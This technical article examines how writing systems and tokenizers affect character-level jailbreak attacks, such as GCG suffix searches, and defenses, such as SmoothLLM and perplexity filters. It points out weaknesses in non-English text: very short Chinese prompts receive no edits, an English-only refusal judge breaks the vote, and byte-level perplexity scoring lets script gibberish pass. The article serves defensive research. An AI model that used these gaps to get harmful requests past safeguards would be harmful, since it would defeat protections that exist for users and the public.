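# How writing systems and tokenizers affect character-level attacks on language models and the defenses against them

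## Characters, scripts and tokenizers

Character-level attacks on language models add, delete, replace or reorder characters in an input to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse, or to get a text past a filter. Some defenses alter characters at random and compare the model's answers, while others measure how improbable a text is or clean up unusual characters before the model reads them. Researchers designed and tested most of these methods on English in ASCII, a set of 128 characters that covers the unaccented Latin letters, the digits and common punctuation. In ASCII, each letter on the screen is one character in memory and one byte on disk, but this correspondence doesn't hold in most of the world's writing. A language model usually doesn't read letters, characters or bytes directly, because a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into different units, called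 tokens.

### Code points, bytes and what a reader sees

Nearly all software stores text in Unicode, a standard that covers scripts (writing systems) rather than languages. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Supported Scripts*, a script such as Latin may be used to write tens or even hundreds of languages, while Hangul is typically used only for Korean. Japanese mixes several scripts in one sentence.

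Unicode assigns each letter, mark, digit and symbol a number called a code point, and most programs count code points when they report a text's length in characters. Computers store code points as bytes, usually with a scheme called UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each. In examples from the Rust programming language's documentation, a Latin letter such as those in "Hola" takes one byte, and a Cyrillic letter takes two, so a 12-letter Russian greeting takes 24 bytes. A Devanagari letter, as in Hindi, takes three. The first byte of a Cyrillic letter is not a valid character on its own. Changing single bytes at random will therefore misspell an English word, but it can turn a Russian word into bytes that are not valid text.

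Code points do not match what readers call characters either. Many are combining marks, which attach to the letter before them, so a "g" with two dots above it is one character to a reader but two code points. The Unicode Consortium (2025) describes grapheme clusters as a best-effort approximation of the reader's characters that a program can compute without knowing the language or the font. The rules mostly list places where a program may not split text, such as before a combining mark, inside a Korean syllable, or within certain groups of joined Indian consonants. Andj, a contributor to a World Wide Web Consortium discussion, points out that the rule for Indian consonants arrived with Unicode 15.1, and that a Bengali syllable that used to count as two clusters now counts as one. Programs with different versions of Unicode can therefore compute different lengths for the same Bengali or Hindi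 text.

Unicode assigns different code points to letters of different scripts even when they look the same, a principle set out in the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. For example, the Russian greeting in the Rust documentation begins with the capital letter Ze (З), and the Rust team warns readers that it is not the number 3. A person may confuse the two characters, but a tokenizer or a program that compares code points will always distinguish them.

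Other code points are invisible. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters fuse, and Indic languages use them in ordinary spelling. The joiner also combines several emoji into one. Under the grapheme cluster rules, both belong to the same cluster as the preceding character, so inserting one into a word adds a code point and three bytes but no grapheme clusters. A zero-width space, which Khmer writers may put between words, forms its own cluster even though it is invisible.

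Unicode also often allows two spellings of the same visible text. An accented letter can be a single code point or a plain letter followed by a mark; a Korean syllable can be a single code point or a string of its parts. Normalization rewrites such variants into one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, two of which come up constantly in work on language models:

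- **NFC** takes every character apart, sorts the marks into a fixed order, and puts the pieces back together wherever a ready-made code point exists. The text should look exactly as it did before.
- **NFKC** also erases certain differences of form. A superscript 5 becomes an ordinary 5, the joined "fi" of typeset books becomes two letters, and half-width and full-width Japanese katakana become identical.

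Neither normalization form merges letters from different scripts that look alike, so the Cyrillic letter Ze is left unchanged. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because it can remove distinctions that carry meaning. All four forms leave pure ASCII text unchanged, so an English test set in ASCII cannot reveal any damage from normalization.

### What one character carries

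Scripts differ in how much of the language a single sign represents. In *The Unicode Standard* (2014), the Unicode Consortium sorts them into a few types but cautions that many scripts mix features of several.

An alphabet, such as Latin, Greek or Cyrillic, has full letters for both consonants and vowels, and each letter stands for roughly one sound. An abjad, such as Arabic or Hebrew, has letters for consonants and some long vowels. Writers usually leave out the other vowels or add them as small marks above and below the line. Whether they write all the vowels depends on the language as well as the script. *Script features*, r12a's online comparison of scripts, lists Arabic three times because Kashmiri and Uyghur use Arabic letters but write all their vowels, which makes the script an alphabet for those languages.

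Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil, Thai and most other scripts of South and Southeast Asia are abugidas, in which each consonant letter has a built-in vowel, usually "a". A dependent vowel sign replaces that vowel, so the letter for "ka" plus the sign for "i" reads "ki". Another sign, the virama, removes the vowel so that two consonants can join. In Devanagari these signs are combining marks. They make up a large part of any Hindi text and have no meaning apart from the letter they attach to.

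Korean Hangul groups letters called jamo into one square block per syllable. Each block has an initial consonant, a vowel, and sometimes a final consonant. Unicode has code points for both whole blocks and individual jamo, so a Korean code point may represent a syllable or a single sound, depending on how the software saved the file. A Chinese character carries more information than either because it usually represents a word or a meaningful part of one. Most Chinese words take two or more characters.

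Not all languages are also written with capital letters or with spaces between words. The Unicode Consortium's *Character Properties, Case Mappings & Names FAQ* lists Latin, Greek, Armenian and Cyrillic as the most widely used modern scripts with capital and small letters. Microsoft's *Case mapping* names Arabic, Hangul and Thai among the many scripts that have a single case. An attack or test that swaps capitals for small letters has no effect on text in single-case scripts. Chinese has no mark between words, Tibetan marks the ends of syllables with a special sign, and Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables. A program needs a dictionary or some comparable aid to find words reliably in Thai, Lao, Chinese or Japanese.

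A greeting in four languages illustrates the different counts. The Korean greeting appears twice, once with one code point per syllable and once with each syllable split into jamo. The two versions should look identical on screen.

| Greeting | Code points | UTF-8 bytes | Grapheme clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: Hello | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hindi: नमस्ते | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Korean, composed: 안녕하세요 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
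| Korean, decomposed: 안녕하세요 | 12 | 36 | 5 |
| Chinese: 你好 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Only the English greeting has the same count in every column. The Hindi word has three clusters under the current rules, but the Rust documentation gives four, which was correct before the rule on joined consonants was added. NFC recombines the twelve Korean code points into five. Changing one character has very uneven effects, since it alters a fifth of "Hello", half of the Chinese greeting, and one sound out of twelve in the decomposed Korean.

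### How a tokenizer cuts text

A language model represents every text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured nine public tokenizers with vocabularies of 68,096 to 262,144 tokens. A frequent English word is usually a single token, while rarer and misspelled words are split into several tokens. Character-level attacks affect models because one wrong letter can replace a familiar token with three or four that the model has seldom seen in that order.

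Most tokenizers start with **pre-tokenization**, in which a fixed pattern splits the text into chunks, typically at spaces, punctuation and digits, before any learned rules apply. No token can span two chunks, so the pattern has a large effect on the final tokens. A Chinese clause without spaces can remain one long chunk, and some patterns separate Indic vowel signs from their consonants because their designers accounted for letters but overlooked combining marks.

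To train a **byte-pair encoding** (BPE) tokenizer, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. If English dominates the training text, common English endings become tokens early, while a syllable of Odia may never become a token.

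**WordPiece** also merges pairs, but it chooses the merge that most raises the probability of the training text. This favours pieces that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. To split a word, it takes the longest vocabulary piece that matches the start, then the longest that matches the start of the remainder, and so on. In the usual version, if any character in a word is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

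**Unigram** starts with a large set of candidate tokens and shrinks it, whereas BPE starts small and adds tokens. Unigram assigns each candidate a probability and removes those whose removal least lowers the probability of the training text. It then splits new text into the most probable sequence of tokens. SentencePiece, a widely used software package, can train either BPE or Unigram on raw text. It treats the space as one more symbol, which is convenient for languages written without spaces between words.

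**Byte-level** BPE starts with the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so no text can fall outside the vocabulary. However, a letter from a script that was rare in training may break into two or three tokens, none of which is a character by itself. Some models skip the merging and take raw bytes as input. For these models, the byte column of the greeting table gives the input length, and the Hindi greeting is more than three times as long as the English one. All nine tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues measured use BPE or its byte-level variant.

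A vocabulary nearly always allows the same string to be split in more than one way. If it contained every possible piece, a string of *n* characters would have 2^(*n*−1) segmentations, so "time" would have eight and a ten-letter word more than 500. The tokenizer produces just one. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) call it the canonical tokenization in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, and note that today's models see almost nothing else during training. Any other sequence of tokens that decodes to the same string is non-canonical, and is therefore unfamiliar input for the model.

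### Fragmentation

How finely a tokenizer cuts a language is its fragmentation, or fertility: the average number of tokens per word. The measure runs into trouble where words have no visible edges, since the result for Thai or Chinese then depends on whose dictionary found the words. Arimbur and colleagues get around this with translations. They took 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection that professional translators rendered into many languages, and divided the number of tokens in each language by the number of tokens in the matching English sentences. For a language *L* this parity ratio is

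*P*(*L*) = (tokens in all sentences of *L*) / (tokens in the same sentences in English).

A ratio of 2 means that a language needs twice as many tokens as English for the same content. A tokenizer that is inefficient on English therefore gets a lower ratio, which makes it look better than it is. One of the nine tokenizers, Sarvam-1, needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's, but that is too little to change the large differences.

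Those differences are very large. Hindi has a ratio of 4.78 on cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4, 1.57 on o200k_base, which OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, and 1.14 on the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, from an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages. The language and its script, Devanagari, are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the tokenizers. cl100k_base averages about one Devanagari character per token, so its vocabulary contains hardly any Hindi words. Ghosh and Jyothi found much the same for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model. In nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, its canonical tokenization is nearly the same as splitting the text into single characters.

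With the tokenizer held fixed, the script makes just as much difference. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.72 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, 5.01 times as many for Odia, and 13.72 times as many for Santali in its Ol Chiki script. Kashmiri gives the clearest comparison because FLORES-200 has it in both Arabic and Devanagari scripts. Qwen2.5 needs fewer tokens for the Arabic version, at 3.45 times the English count against 4.37 for the Devanagari. The order reverses on GPT-4o's tokenizer, at 2.58 for Arabic and 2.20 for Devanagari, and on Sarvam-1, at 7.25 and 1.74. Because fragmentation depends on both the script and the tokenizer, it makes little sense to call a language or script "highly fragmented" without naming the tokenizer.

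The number of tokens a text needs depends on its script, the tokenizer, and how much of the language the tokenizer's training text contained. Assamese and Bengali share a script, yet Sarvam-1 needs 2.77 times as many tokens as English for Assamese and 1.11 times as many for Bengali. Mizo uses Latin letters but still needs 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokenizer Arimbur and colleagues studied. They connect this with how little Mizo there is on the web.

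Romanization, the writing of a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, allows a closer comparison, since the words stay the same. Arimbur and colleagues used Dakshina, a dataset in which native speakers romanized about 10,000 Wikipedia strings in each of 12 South Asian languages. They divided the tokens of the romanized string by those of the original, so that a figure below 1 means Latin letters are cheaper. Four of the languages are enough to see the pattern:

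| Tokenizer | Hindi | Tamil | Urdu | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cl100k_base (GPT-4) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| o200k_base (GPT-4o) | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

On cl100k_base, romanized text needs only 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as native-script text across all 12 languages. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two need about the same number for most languages. On the Sarvam tokenizers, romanized text needs more tokens for most languages. Sinhala and Sindhi are exceptions on both, though Sindhi only narrowly on Sarvam-30B and 105B, with a ratio of 0.92. Urdu is an exception only on Sarvam-1, which handles Arabic letters badly. The Dakshina dataset contains formal prose and careful romanization, so the ratios could differ for everyday messages, where people improvise spellings.

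A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens does not necessarily split words in meaningful places. Arimbur and colleagues also checked where tokenizers split Hindi and Marathi words, and no tokenizer placed more than 35% of its splits at the boundary of a meaningful part, such as a stem or an ending. They did not measure how well any model answers. Their token counts describe the model's input and roughly what it costs to process. They estimate that a customer-support bot on GPT-4o that costs about 56,600 rupees a month in English would cost about 283,600 in Odia. A defense that runs the model several times on every prompt would multiply both costs.

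### The question of transfer

Three methods recur in research on character-level robustness. A suffix attack adds a string to the end of a request to make the model comply. The string is found by automatic search and is usually meaningless to people. A perturbation defense runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. The alterations should break an attack string but leave an honest request readable. A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose tokens are improbable on average under a language model, as the tokens of machine-made strings often are.

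Character-level attacks and defenses involve numbers that somebody has to choose or measure, such as how many characters to alter, how improbable a text must be before it is flagged, and how often an attack succeeds. Numbers measured in English reflect a language with one byte per letter, spaces between words and a tokenizer that stores most of its vocabulary as whole words. Ghosh and Jyothi argue that, because English is privileged in this way, findings about its robustness should not be assumed to hold for other languages. Their argument leaves open the direction of the error. Heavy fragmentation might make a Hindi prompt more fragile under random edits, cause a filter to flag a harmless prompt, or hamper the attacker's search as much as the defender's. The open question is whether a result from English in ASCII still holds when the script, the tokenizer or both change.

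## What suffix attacks and perturbation defenses assume about characters

Some of the dependence on English is in the algorithms themselves, where a reader can find it without running a model. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines a kind of attack, a defense against it and a mathematical guarantee for the defense, all in terms of strings of characters. Although these definitions would fit any script, the paper fills them in with programs and numbers that fit English.

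### The suffix problem

The attacker starts with a goal string *G*, a request that the model should refuse, and looks for a suffix *S*. If [*G*; *S*] is the two strings joined together and LLM(*P*) is the model's response to a prompt *P*, the problem is

find *S* such that JB(LLM([*G*; *S*])) = 1.

JB, short for jailbreak, is a judge that returns 1 if a response contains the objectionable content and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is the share of attempts for which JB returns 1. Both strings consist of characters from an alphabet with *v* members, which could in principle be all of Unicode.

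Robey and colleagues ran most of their experiments with GCG, an automatic suffix search, and for these they followed earlier work in using a list of English phrases as the judge. This judge scores a response as a jailbreak unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a polite refusal in Korean counts as a successful attack. For other attacks they used GPT-4 or Llama Guard, a classifier model, neither of which depends on a fixed list of English phrases.

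### Random edits and a vote

Robey and colleagues noticed that machine-made suffixes are fragile. If a few characters change, most suffixes stop working. Their perturbation defense, SmoothLLM, edits a share *q* of the characters in each of *N* copies of the prompt, in one of three ways:

- *Insert* picks *q* percent of the characters at random and adds a random character after each.
- *Swap* picks *q* percent of the characters at random and replaces each with a random character.
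- *Patch* replaces one unbroken block that makes up *q* percent of the prompt.

The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it has a suffix or where the suffix begins. The model answers all *N* copies, and the judge scores the answers. If more than half are jailbreaks, the vote is 1. Otherwise, including in a tie, it is 0. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer that agrees with the vote.

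This vote fails if the judge can't recognize refusals in the language of the answers. Suppose a model answers a Korean prompt in Korean and the judge checks only for English refusals. Every answer scores 1, whether the model complied or refused, so every answer agrees with the vote. SmoothLLM then returns any one of them, and its *N* queries give no more protection than one.

In English, GCG suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama2, two open chat models. When Robey and colleagues edited only the suffix, changing 10% of its characters was enough to push attack success below 1% for some kinds of edit. It is unclear which kinds, because their text lists insertions and patches but the chart caption lists swaps. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defenses, repeats the claim about insertions and patches.

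The full defense edits the whole prompt. With swaps and more than six copies, it reduced attack success to below 1% on both models. With only two copies at *q* = 10%, the attack success rate on Vicuna was 13.9% for swaps, 19.1% for insertions and 39.8% for patches. *SmoothLLM* claims a new state of the art in the preprint's abstract, but only "improved robustness" in the abstract of the later published version.

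The edits also make the model less accurate on harmless prompts. On PIQA, an English test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama2 scored 76.7% without the defense. With twenty copies at *q* = 5%, it scored 70.3% under patches and 64.3% under swaps. At *q* = 20%, the model sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words. The phrase-matching judge then recorded a jailbreak, because the reply contained no refusal phrase from the list. Robey and colleagues call this crossing the incoherency threshold. They advise keeping *q* small enough to preserve the meaning of the prompt, but give no way to find that value for another script.

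The paper also proposes a variant meant to avoid degrading answers for honest users, in which the model answers the unedited prompt unless every edited copy produces a jailbreak. Read literally, the model would answer an attacked prompt in its original form whenever the edits disabled the attack in at least one copy. It's hard to see how this could have produced the low attack success rates the paper reports for the variant.

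### An alphabet of 100 characters

SmoothLLM draws its random characters from the Python constant `string.printable`, according to the paper's appendix. The constant holds 100 characters, all of them ASCII: ten digits, 52 Latin letters, 32 punctuation marks and symbols, and six kinds of white space, such as tabs and line breaks. SmoothLLM draws from this same set whatever script the prompt is written in. A later toolkit, PandaGuard, uses the same constant in its *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*.

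About half of the random characters are letters, so in an English prompt the result often resembles a typing error. It never does in a Chinese prompt, where a swap replaces a Chinese character with a Latin letter, a digit or a percent sign. An insertion leaves all the Chinese characters in order, so anyone could restore a purely Chinese prompt by deleting the ASCII. The inserted character still changes the tokens, because a token that covered both of its neighbours no longer matches.

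In composed Korean text, a swap removes a whole syllable, and an insertion adds a character between intact syllables. In text decomposed into jamo, a swap removes one jamo and can leave the rest of the syllable block without its first consonant or its vowel. An insertion can split a block, and NFC can't rejoin the parts while an ASCII character separates them.

Devanagari gives the widest range of outcomes from a single edit. Take the syllable "ki", which consists of the letter for "ka" and a vowel sign:

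- If a swap hits the vowel sign, the built-in vowel comes back and the syllable reads "ka", followed by a stray ASCII character.
- If it hits the consonant, the vowel sign attaches to the ASCII character that replaced it.
- An insertion between the two restores "ka" and also leaves the vowel sign on the inserted character.

A swap that removes a virama separates two joined consonants. Swaps that hit a combining mark like this are ordinary in Hindi, since two of the six code points in the greeting *namaste* are such marks. SmoothLLM has no rule that keeps a mark with its letter, and its designers had no reason to write one for English.

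Attackers' random edits have similar limits. Best-of-N Jailbreaking repeatedly samples altered versions of a request, and its text changes rely on letter case, words separated by spaces, and printable ASCII characters.

A defender could replace each character with one from the same script or character class. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a defense that instead adds random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model. This defense needs no alphabet, but unlike SmoothLLM, it requires access to the model's internals. It still depends on the tokenizer, since a language that takes five times as many tokens to express the same content gets five times as many noisy embeddings.

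### How many characters change

SmoothLLM edits *M* = ⌊*qm*⌋ characters in a prompt of *m* characters, where the brackets mean rounding down. Python counts code points, so the same request gets a different number of edits in different scripts:

| Request | Code points | Edits at *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Please tell me how to get to the nearest train station | 54 | 5 |
| कृपया मुझे बताइए कि निकटतम रेलवे स्टेशन कैसे पहुँचें | 52 | 5 |
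| 가장 가까운 기차역에 어떻게 가는지 알려 주세요 (composed) | 26 | 2 |
| The same Korean text, decomposed into jamo | 52 | 5 |
| 请告诉我怎么去最近的火车站 | 13 | 1 |

SmoothLLM makes as many edits to the Hindi request as to the English one, though many of them will hit combining marks. The Korean request gets two edits if the text is composed and five if it is decomposed. The Chinese request gets one, and a prompt of nine code points or fewer gets none, so SmoothLLM sends the model *N* identical copies. Few English prompts are that short, but nine characters are enough for a complete question in Chinese.

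### The guarantee under k-instability

Robey and colleagues also calculate how likely SmoothLLM is to stop a suffix attack. They assume the suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds if fewer have. They count changes by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings of equal length differ. Insertions alter the length, so the guarantee covers only swaps and patches.

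For swaps the derivation takes three steps. Let *m_S* be the length of the suffix, and let *X* be the number of edited positions that fall inside it. The defense picks *M* of the *m* positions, and all C(*m*, *M*) possible choices are equally likely. Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. To get exactly *i* edits in the suffix, the defense must pick *i* of its *m_S* positions and the other *M* − *i* from the rest of the prompt. This gives the hypergeometric distribution, familiar from drawing coloured balls without putting them back:

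Pr[*X* = *i*] = C(*m_S*, *i*) · C(*m* − *m_S*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*).

An edit doesn't always change anything, because the random character may happen to be the one already there. With an alphabet of *v* characters that has probability 1/*v*, so each edit is a real change with probability (*v* − 1)/*v*. The probability α that a single copy defeats the attack is the probability of at least *k* real changes in the suffix:

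α = Σ Pr[*X* = *i*] · Σ C(*i*, *ℓ*) · ((*v* − 1)/*v*)^*ℓ* · (1/*v*)^(*i* − *ℓ*),

where *i* runs from *k* to the smaller of *M* and *m_S*, and *ℓ* runs from *k* to *i*.

Finally, the vote succeeds if at least half of the *N* copies defeat the attack. The copies are independent, so the defense success probability is

DSP = Σ C(*N*, *t*) · α^*t* · (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), with *t* running from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*.

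The June 2024 revision of the paper has C(*M*, *i*) in this formula where C(*m_S*, *i*) belongs, and the same error appears in the formal statement and in the lemma behind it. For example, if a prompt has four characters, two of them in the suffix, one random edit has a one-half chance of landing in the suffix, but the printed formula gives one quarter. For the average attacked Llama2 prompt, with 168 characters and about 96 in the suffix, the printed probabilities would add up to less than 0.0001 instead of 1. The paper's charts show high defense probabilities, so they presumably use the right count.

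Alphabet size, *v*, affects the corrected formula only through the factor (*v* − 1)/*v*, which is 0.99 for 100 characters and even closer to 1 for larger alphabets. As stated, the theorem applies only to prompts written in the defense's own alphabet, which excludes Hindi and Chinese. It can easily be extended to them. A random ASCII character never matches the Chinese character it replaces, for example, so every swap changes the prompt and the factor becomes exactly 1.

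Length matters far more. The following values assume that the suffix is half the prompt, with *k* = 2, *q* = 10%, *N* = 10 and every edit a real change:

| Code points in prompt | Edits per copy | Per-copy success α | Defense success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 | over 0.9999 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

With the 100-character alphabet and an ASCII prompt, the row for 30 code points would show an α of 0.49 and a defense success of 0.60. The choice of alphabet therefore changes defense success by only about two percentage points there, while going from 100 code points to 30 lowers it by 38. Alphabet size would matter more if the defender drew replacements from a small class. With only a dozen candidates for each position, α at 30 code points drops to 0.44 and defense success to 0.46.

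Using more copies does not protect a short prompt. At α = 0.5, going from ten copies to twenty lowers defense success from 0.62 to 0.59, because ties favour the defender and become rarer. When α is below one half, each copy is more likely to fail than to defeat the attack, so adding copies makes the defense more likely to fail.

The average number of edits in the suffix is *M* · *m_S*/*m*, or roughly *q* · *m_S*, so the length of the request cancels out. A Chinese request followed by 95 ASCII characters of suffix therefore gets about the same guarantee as an English request with the same suffix. The guarantee weakens when the suffix has few code points, as it might if it consisted of Chinese characters or composed Hangul. Experiments are needed to determine how long such suffixes must be.

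Patches behave differently because the block can miss the suffix. In the 100-character prompt, a block of ten can start in 91 places, and from 49 of them it covers at least two suffix characters. That gives an α of 0.54 and a defense success of 0.71, compared with nearly 1 for swaps. At 30 code points, both are at 0.50. Patches therefore depend less on length than swaps do, but only because they do so much worse on long prompts. The 39.8% of attacks on Vicuna that survived two patched copies is consistent with this.

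All these figures depend on *k*, which the theory doesn't determine. For the prompt of 30 code points, defense success is 0.9997 if *k* is 1, 0.62 if *k* is 2, and 0.003 if *k* is 3. Even in English, *k* = 2 is convenient for arithmetic but probably too low. For the average attacked Vicuna prompt, which has 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix, *k* = 2 implies that two swapped copies should stop practically every attack. But Robey and colleagues measured 13.9% getting through, though some of those may be incoherent replies that the judge misclassified.

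The value of *k* could be higher or lower in another script. One Chinese character carries more information than one English letter, so fewer changes might be enough to make a suffix fail. Heavy fragmentation might have the opposite effect. If a tokenizer already splits text almost into single characters, as Ghosh and Jyothi found for Bengali on Qwen3-8B, an edit may replace one small token and leave its neighbours unchanged, whereas in English it can break up a whole word. *k* therefore has to be measured for each combination of script and tokenizer.

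### A guarantee without the cliff

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really do collapse at some number *k*. They took 500 harmful prompts, attacked the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama2 and Vicuna, and edited growing numbers of suffix characters. Attack success fell off gradually. The curve *a* · e^(−*bi*) + *c*, where *i* is the number of edited characters, fitted well in every combination they tried. For GCG suffixes on Llama2 with swaps it was

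attack success ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376*i*) + 0.013.

The proposed explanation for the shape is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters and each edit has a fixed chance of hitting one. The value 0.376 corresponds to a chance of about 31% per edit. The last term means that 1.3% of attacks survive no matter how many characters change. PAIR uses a language model to reword the request persuasively and adds no gibberish. Its success rate declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

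Their certificate replaces the cliff with a tolerance ε. A suffix is (*k*, ε)-unstable if, once at least *k* of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The per-copy success then satisfies

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ Pr[*X* = *i*], with *i* running from *k* to the smaller of *M* and *m_S*.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the correct count, C(*m_S*, *i*). They leave out the alphabet and treat every edit as a real change. This overstates the guarantee very slightly for ASCII prompts and is exact for prompts with no ASCII characters. They relax only the assumption that the attack is certain to fail. The certificate still counts edits by position and requires a measured *k*.

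In the paper's worked example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05 and wants a defense success of 95%. The fitted curve drops below 5% at *k* = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with 100 in the suffix and *q* = 10%, the paper suggests *N* = 10 copies. That is more than needed, since α is at least 0.93 and two copies would already give more than 99%.

A denser script might shrink everything to a third, leaving 80 code points, 33 of them in the suffix. Each copy would then get eight edits, and six must land in the suffix. The bound on α would fall from 0.93 to 0.05, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

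A second, tighter bound also counts the chance that an attack fails after fewer than *k* edits. It takes that chance from the fitted curve, and α is still 0.89 at 80 code points. The choice of bound hardly matters for long English prompts, but for short ones it determines whether there is any guarantee. The tighter bound's guarantee holds only if a curve fitted to edits of English letters also describes edits of other characters, such as Chinese ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that the parameters may not carry over to other models and attacks, and that anyone deploying the method should refit them.

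Patches would be a problem even in English. The paper's curve for patches levels off at 4.3%, so attack success doesn't fall to 5% until about 28 characters have changed, but a patch in the paper's example is only 24 characters long.

### Tests in other scripts

A search found no direct tests of SmoothLLM on prompts in non-Latin scripts, and none of retokenization, a defense that gives the model the same text split into different tokens. Such tests may exist, but several multilingual studies where they would have fit don't include them.

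Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, compared their jailbreak detector with 14 alternatives on 660 prompts in 11 languages, eight of which use non-Latin scripts. They describe SmoothLLM as earlier work but did not run it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, worked with English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. They also cite SmoothLLM, but their main comparison includes no perturbation defense, only a perplexity filter and several safety prompts. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) covers ten languages and six models, and its authors believe it is the first systematic multilingual evaluation of attacks and defenses. The defenses named in its conclusion are classifiers and prompts that ask a model to check its own answer.

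Without such tests, we can only analyze the algorithm. That analysis is reliable for anything the code determines, such as the number of edits, the characters used as replacements, and how a vote fails with an English-only judge, but it can't predict how a model will read the edited text. The formulas above are compatible with two possibilities. A Latin letter in the middle of a Korean word might disrupt a suffix more than a typo does in English, because the model has rarely seen such a mixture. Or the model might ignore the letter because it is easy to recognize as noise, in which case it would still understand the harmful request as well as the harmless ones.

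## Measurements of perplexity and token-count filters outside English

A filter scores a prompt before the model answers it and blocks the prompt if the score crosses a threshold. The two most tested scores are perplexity and the average number of characters per token. Both depend on the number of tokens, so the same text scores differently under different tokenizers. Researchers have measured some of these filters, or similar ones, in languages other than English.

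### Surprise per token

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise, in units called nats. A token that the model considers certain has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

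PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*x_i* | *x*_1, …, *x*_(*i*−1))), with *i* running from 1 to *t*.

A plain perplexity filter computes perplexity once for the whole prompt, which works badly when a short attack string follows a long, ordinary request. Suppose the request has 80 tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, and the suffix has 20 tokens averaging 9. The whole prompt averages 4.2 nats, for a perplexity of only 67. A windowed filter takes the same average over short runs of tokens and flags the prompt if any run exceeds the threshold. A window covering only the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100.

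Perplexity depends as much on the number of tokens as on the total surprise. If a tokenizer splits a text with a total surprise of 200 nats into 20 tokens, the average is 10 nats per token and the perplexity is about 22,000. If another tokenizer splits the same text into 60 tokens, the average is 3.3 nats and the perplexity is about 28. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 flags the text under the first tokenizer and passes it under the second, with the cutoff between 28 and 29 tokens.

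A factor of three between tokenizers is realistic, since GPT-4's tokenizer splits Hindi into about three times as many tokens as GPT-4o's. The example's fixed total of 200 nats is artificial, because different tokenizers normally belong to different models, which assign different probabilities to the same text.

### Unfamiliar words and predictable bytes

Switching from English to a language the model handles poorly affects perplexity in two opposite ways. The model predicts words less accurately, which raises the text's total surprisal. But the tokenizer also splits the text into more tokens, which lowers the average surprisal per token, and many of the extra tokens are easy to predict.

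Byte-level tokenization shows how strong the second effect can be. Of the three bytes in a Devanagari character, the first is always the same, the second has two possible values, and the third carries most of the information. A model that can identify Devanagari but has learned no Hindi would assign equal probability to all 128 code points in the block, giving each character a surprisal of 4.9 nats. With one token per byte, that averages 1.6 nats per token, or a perplexity of 5, which a filter would classify as very fluent text.

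The main block of Chinese characters has 20,992 code points. If a model assigns equal probability to every character in the block, a random string of them has a perplexity of about 21,000 with one token per character, but only 28 with one token per byte. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore flag Chinese gibberish under the first tokenizer but not the second.

Real models do worse than this at the start of a text, where they have no earlier bytes from which to predict the script and can assign the first bytes very low probability. Those bytes have little effect on the average over a long prompt but may dominate it in a short one. The same filter could therefore reject a two-word greeting in Tamil and pass a page of Tamil nonsense.

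Fragmentation also weakens the plain filter against a suffix in Latin letters. If the 80-token request above took 300 tokens in another script with the same total surprise, the perplexity of the whole prompt would drop from 67 to 3.7. The windowed filter would still measure a perplexity of 8,100 on the suffix, but its window covers less text. Ten tokens hold several English words but only about ten Devanagari characters, or roughly two words, on GPT-4's tokenizer.

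### Bits per byte

One way to remove the token count is to divide the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (total surprise in nats) / (ln 2 · number of bytes).

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. The text with 200 nats now has the same score whether it has 20 tokens or 60.

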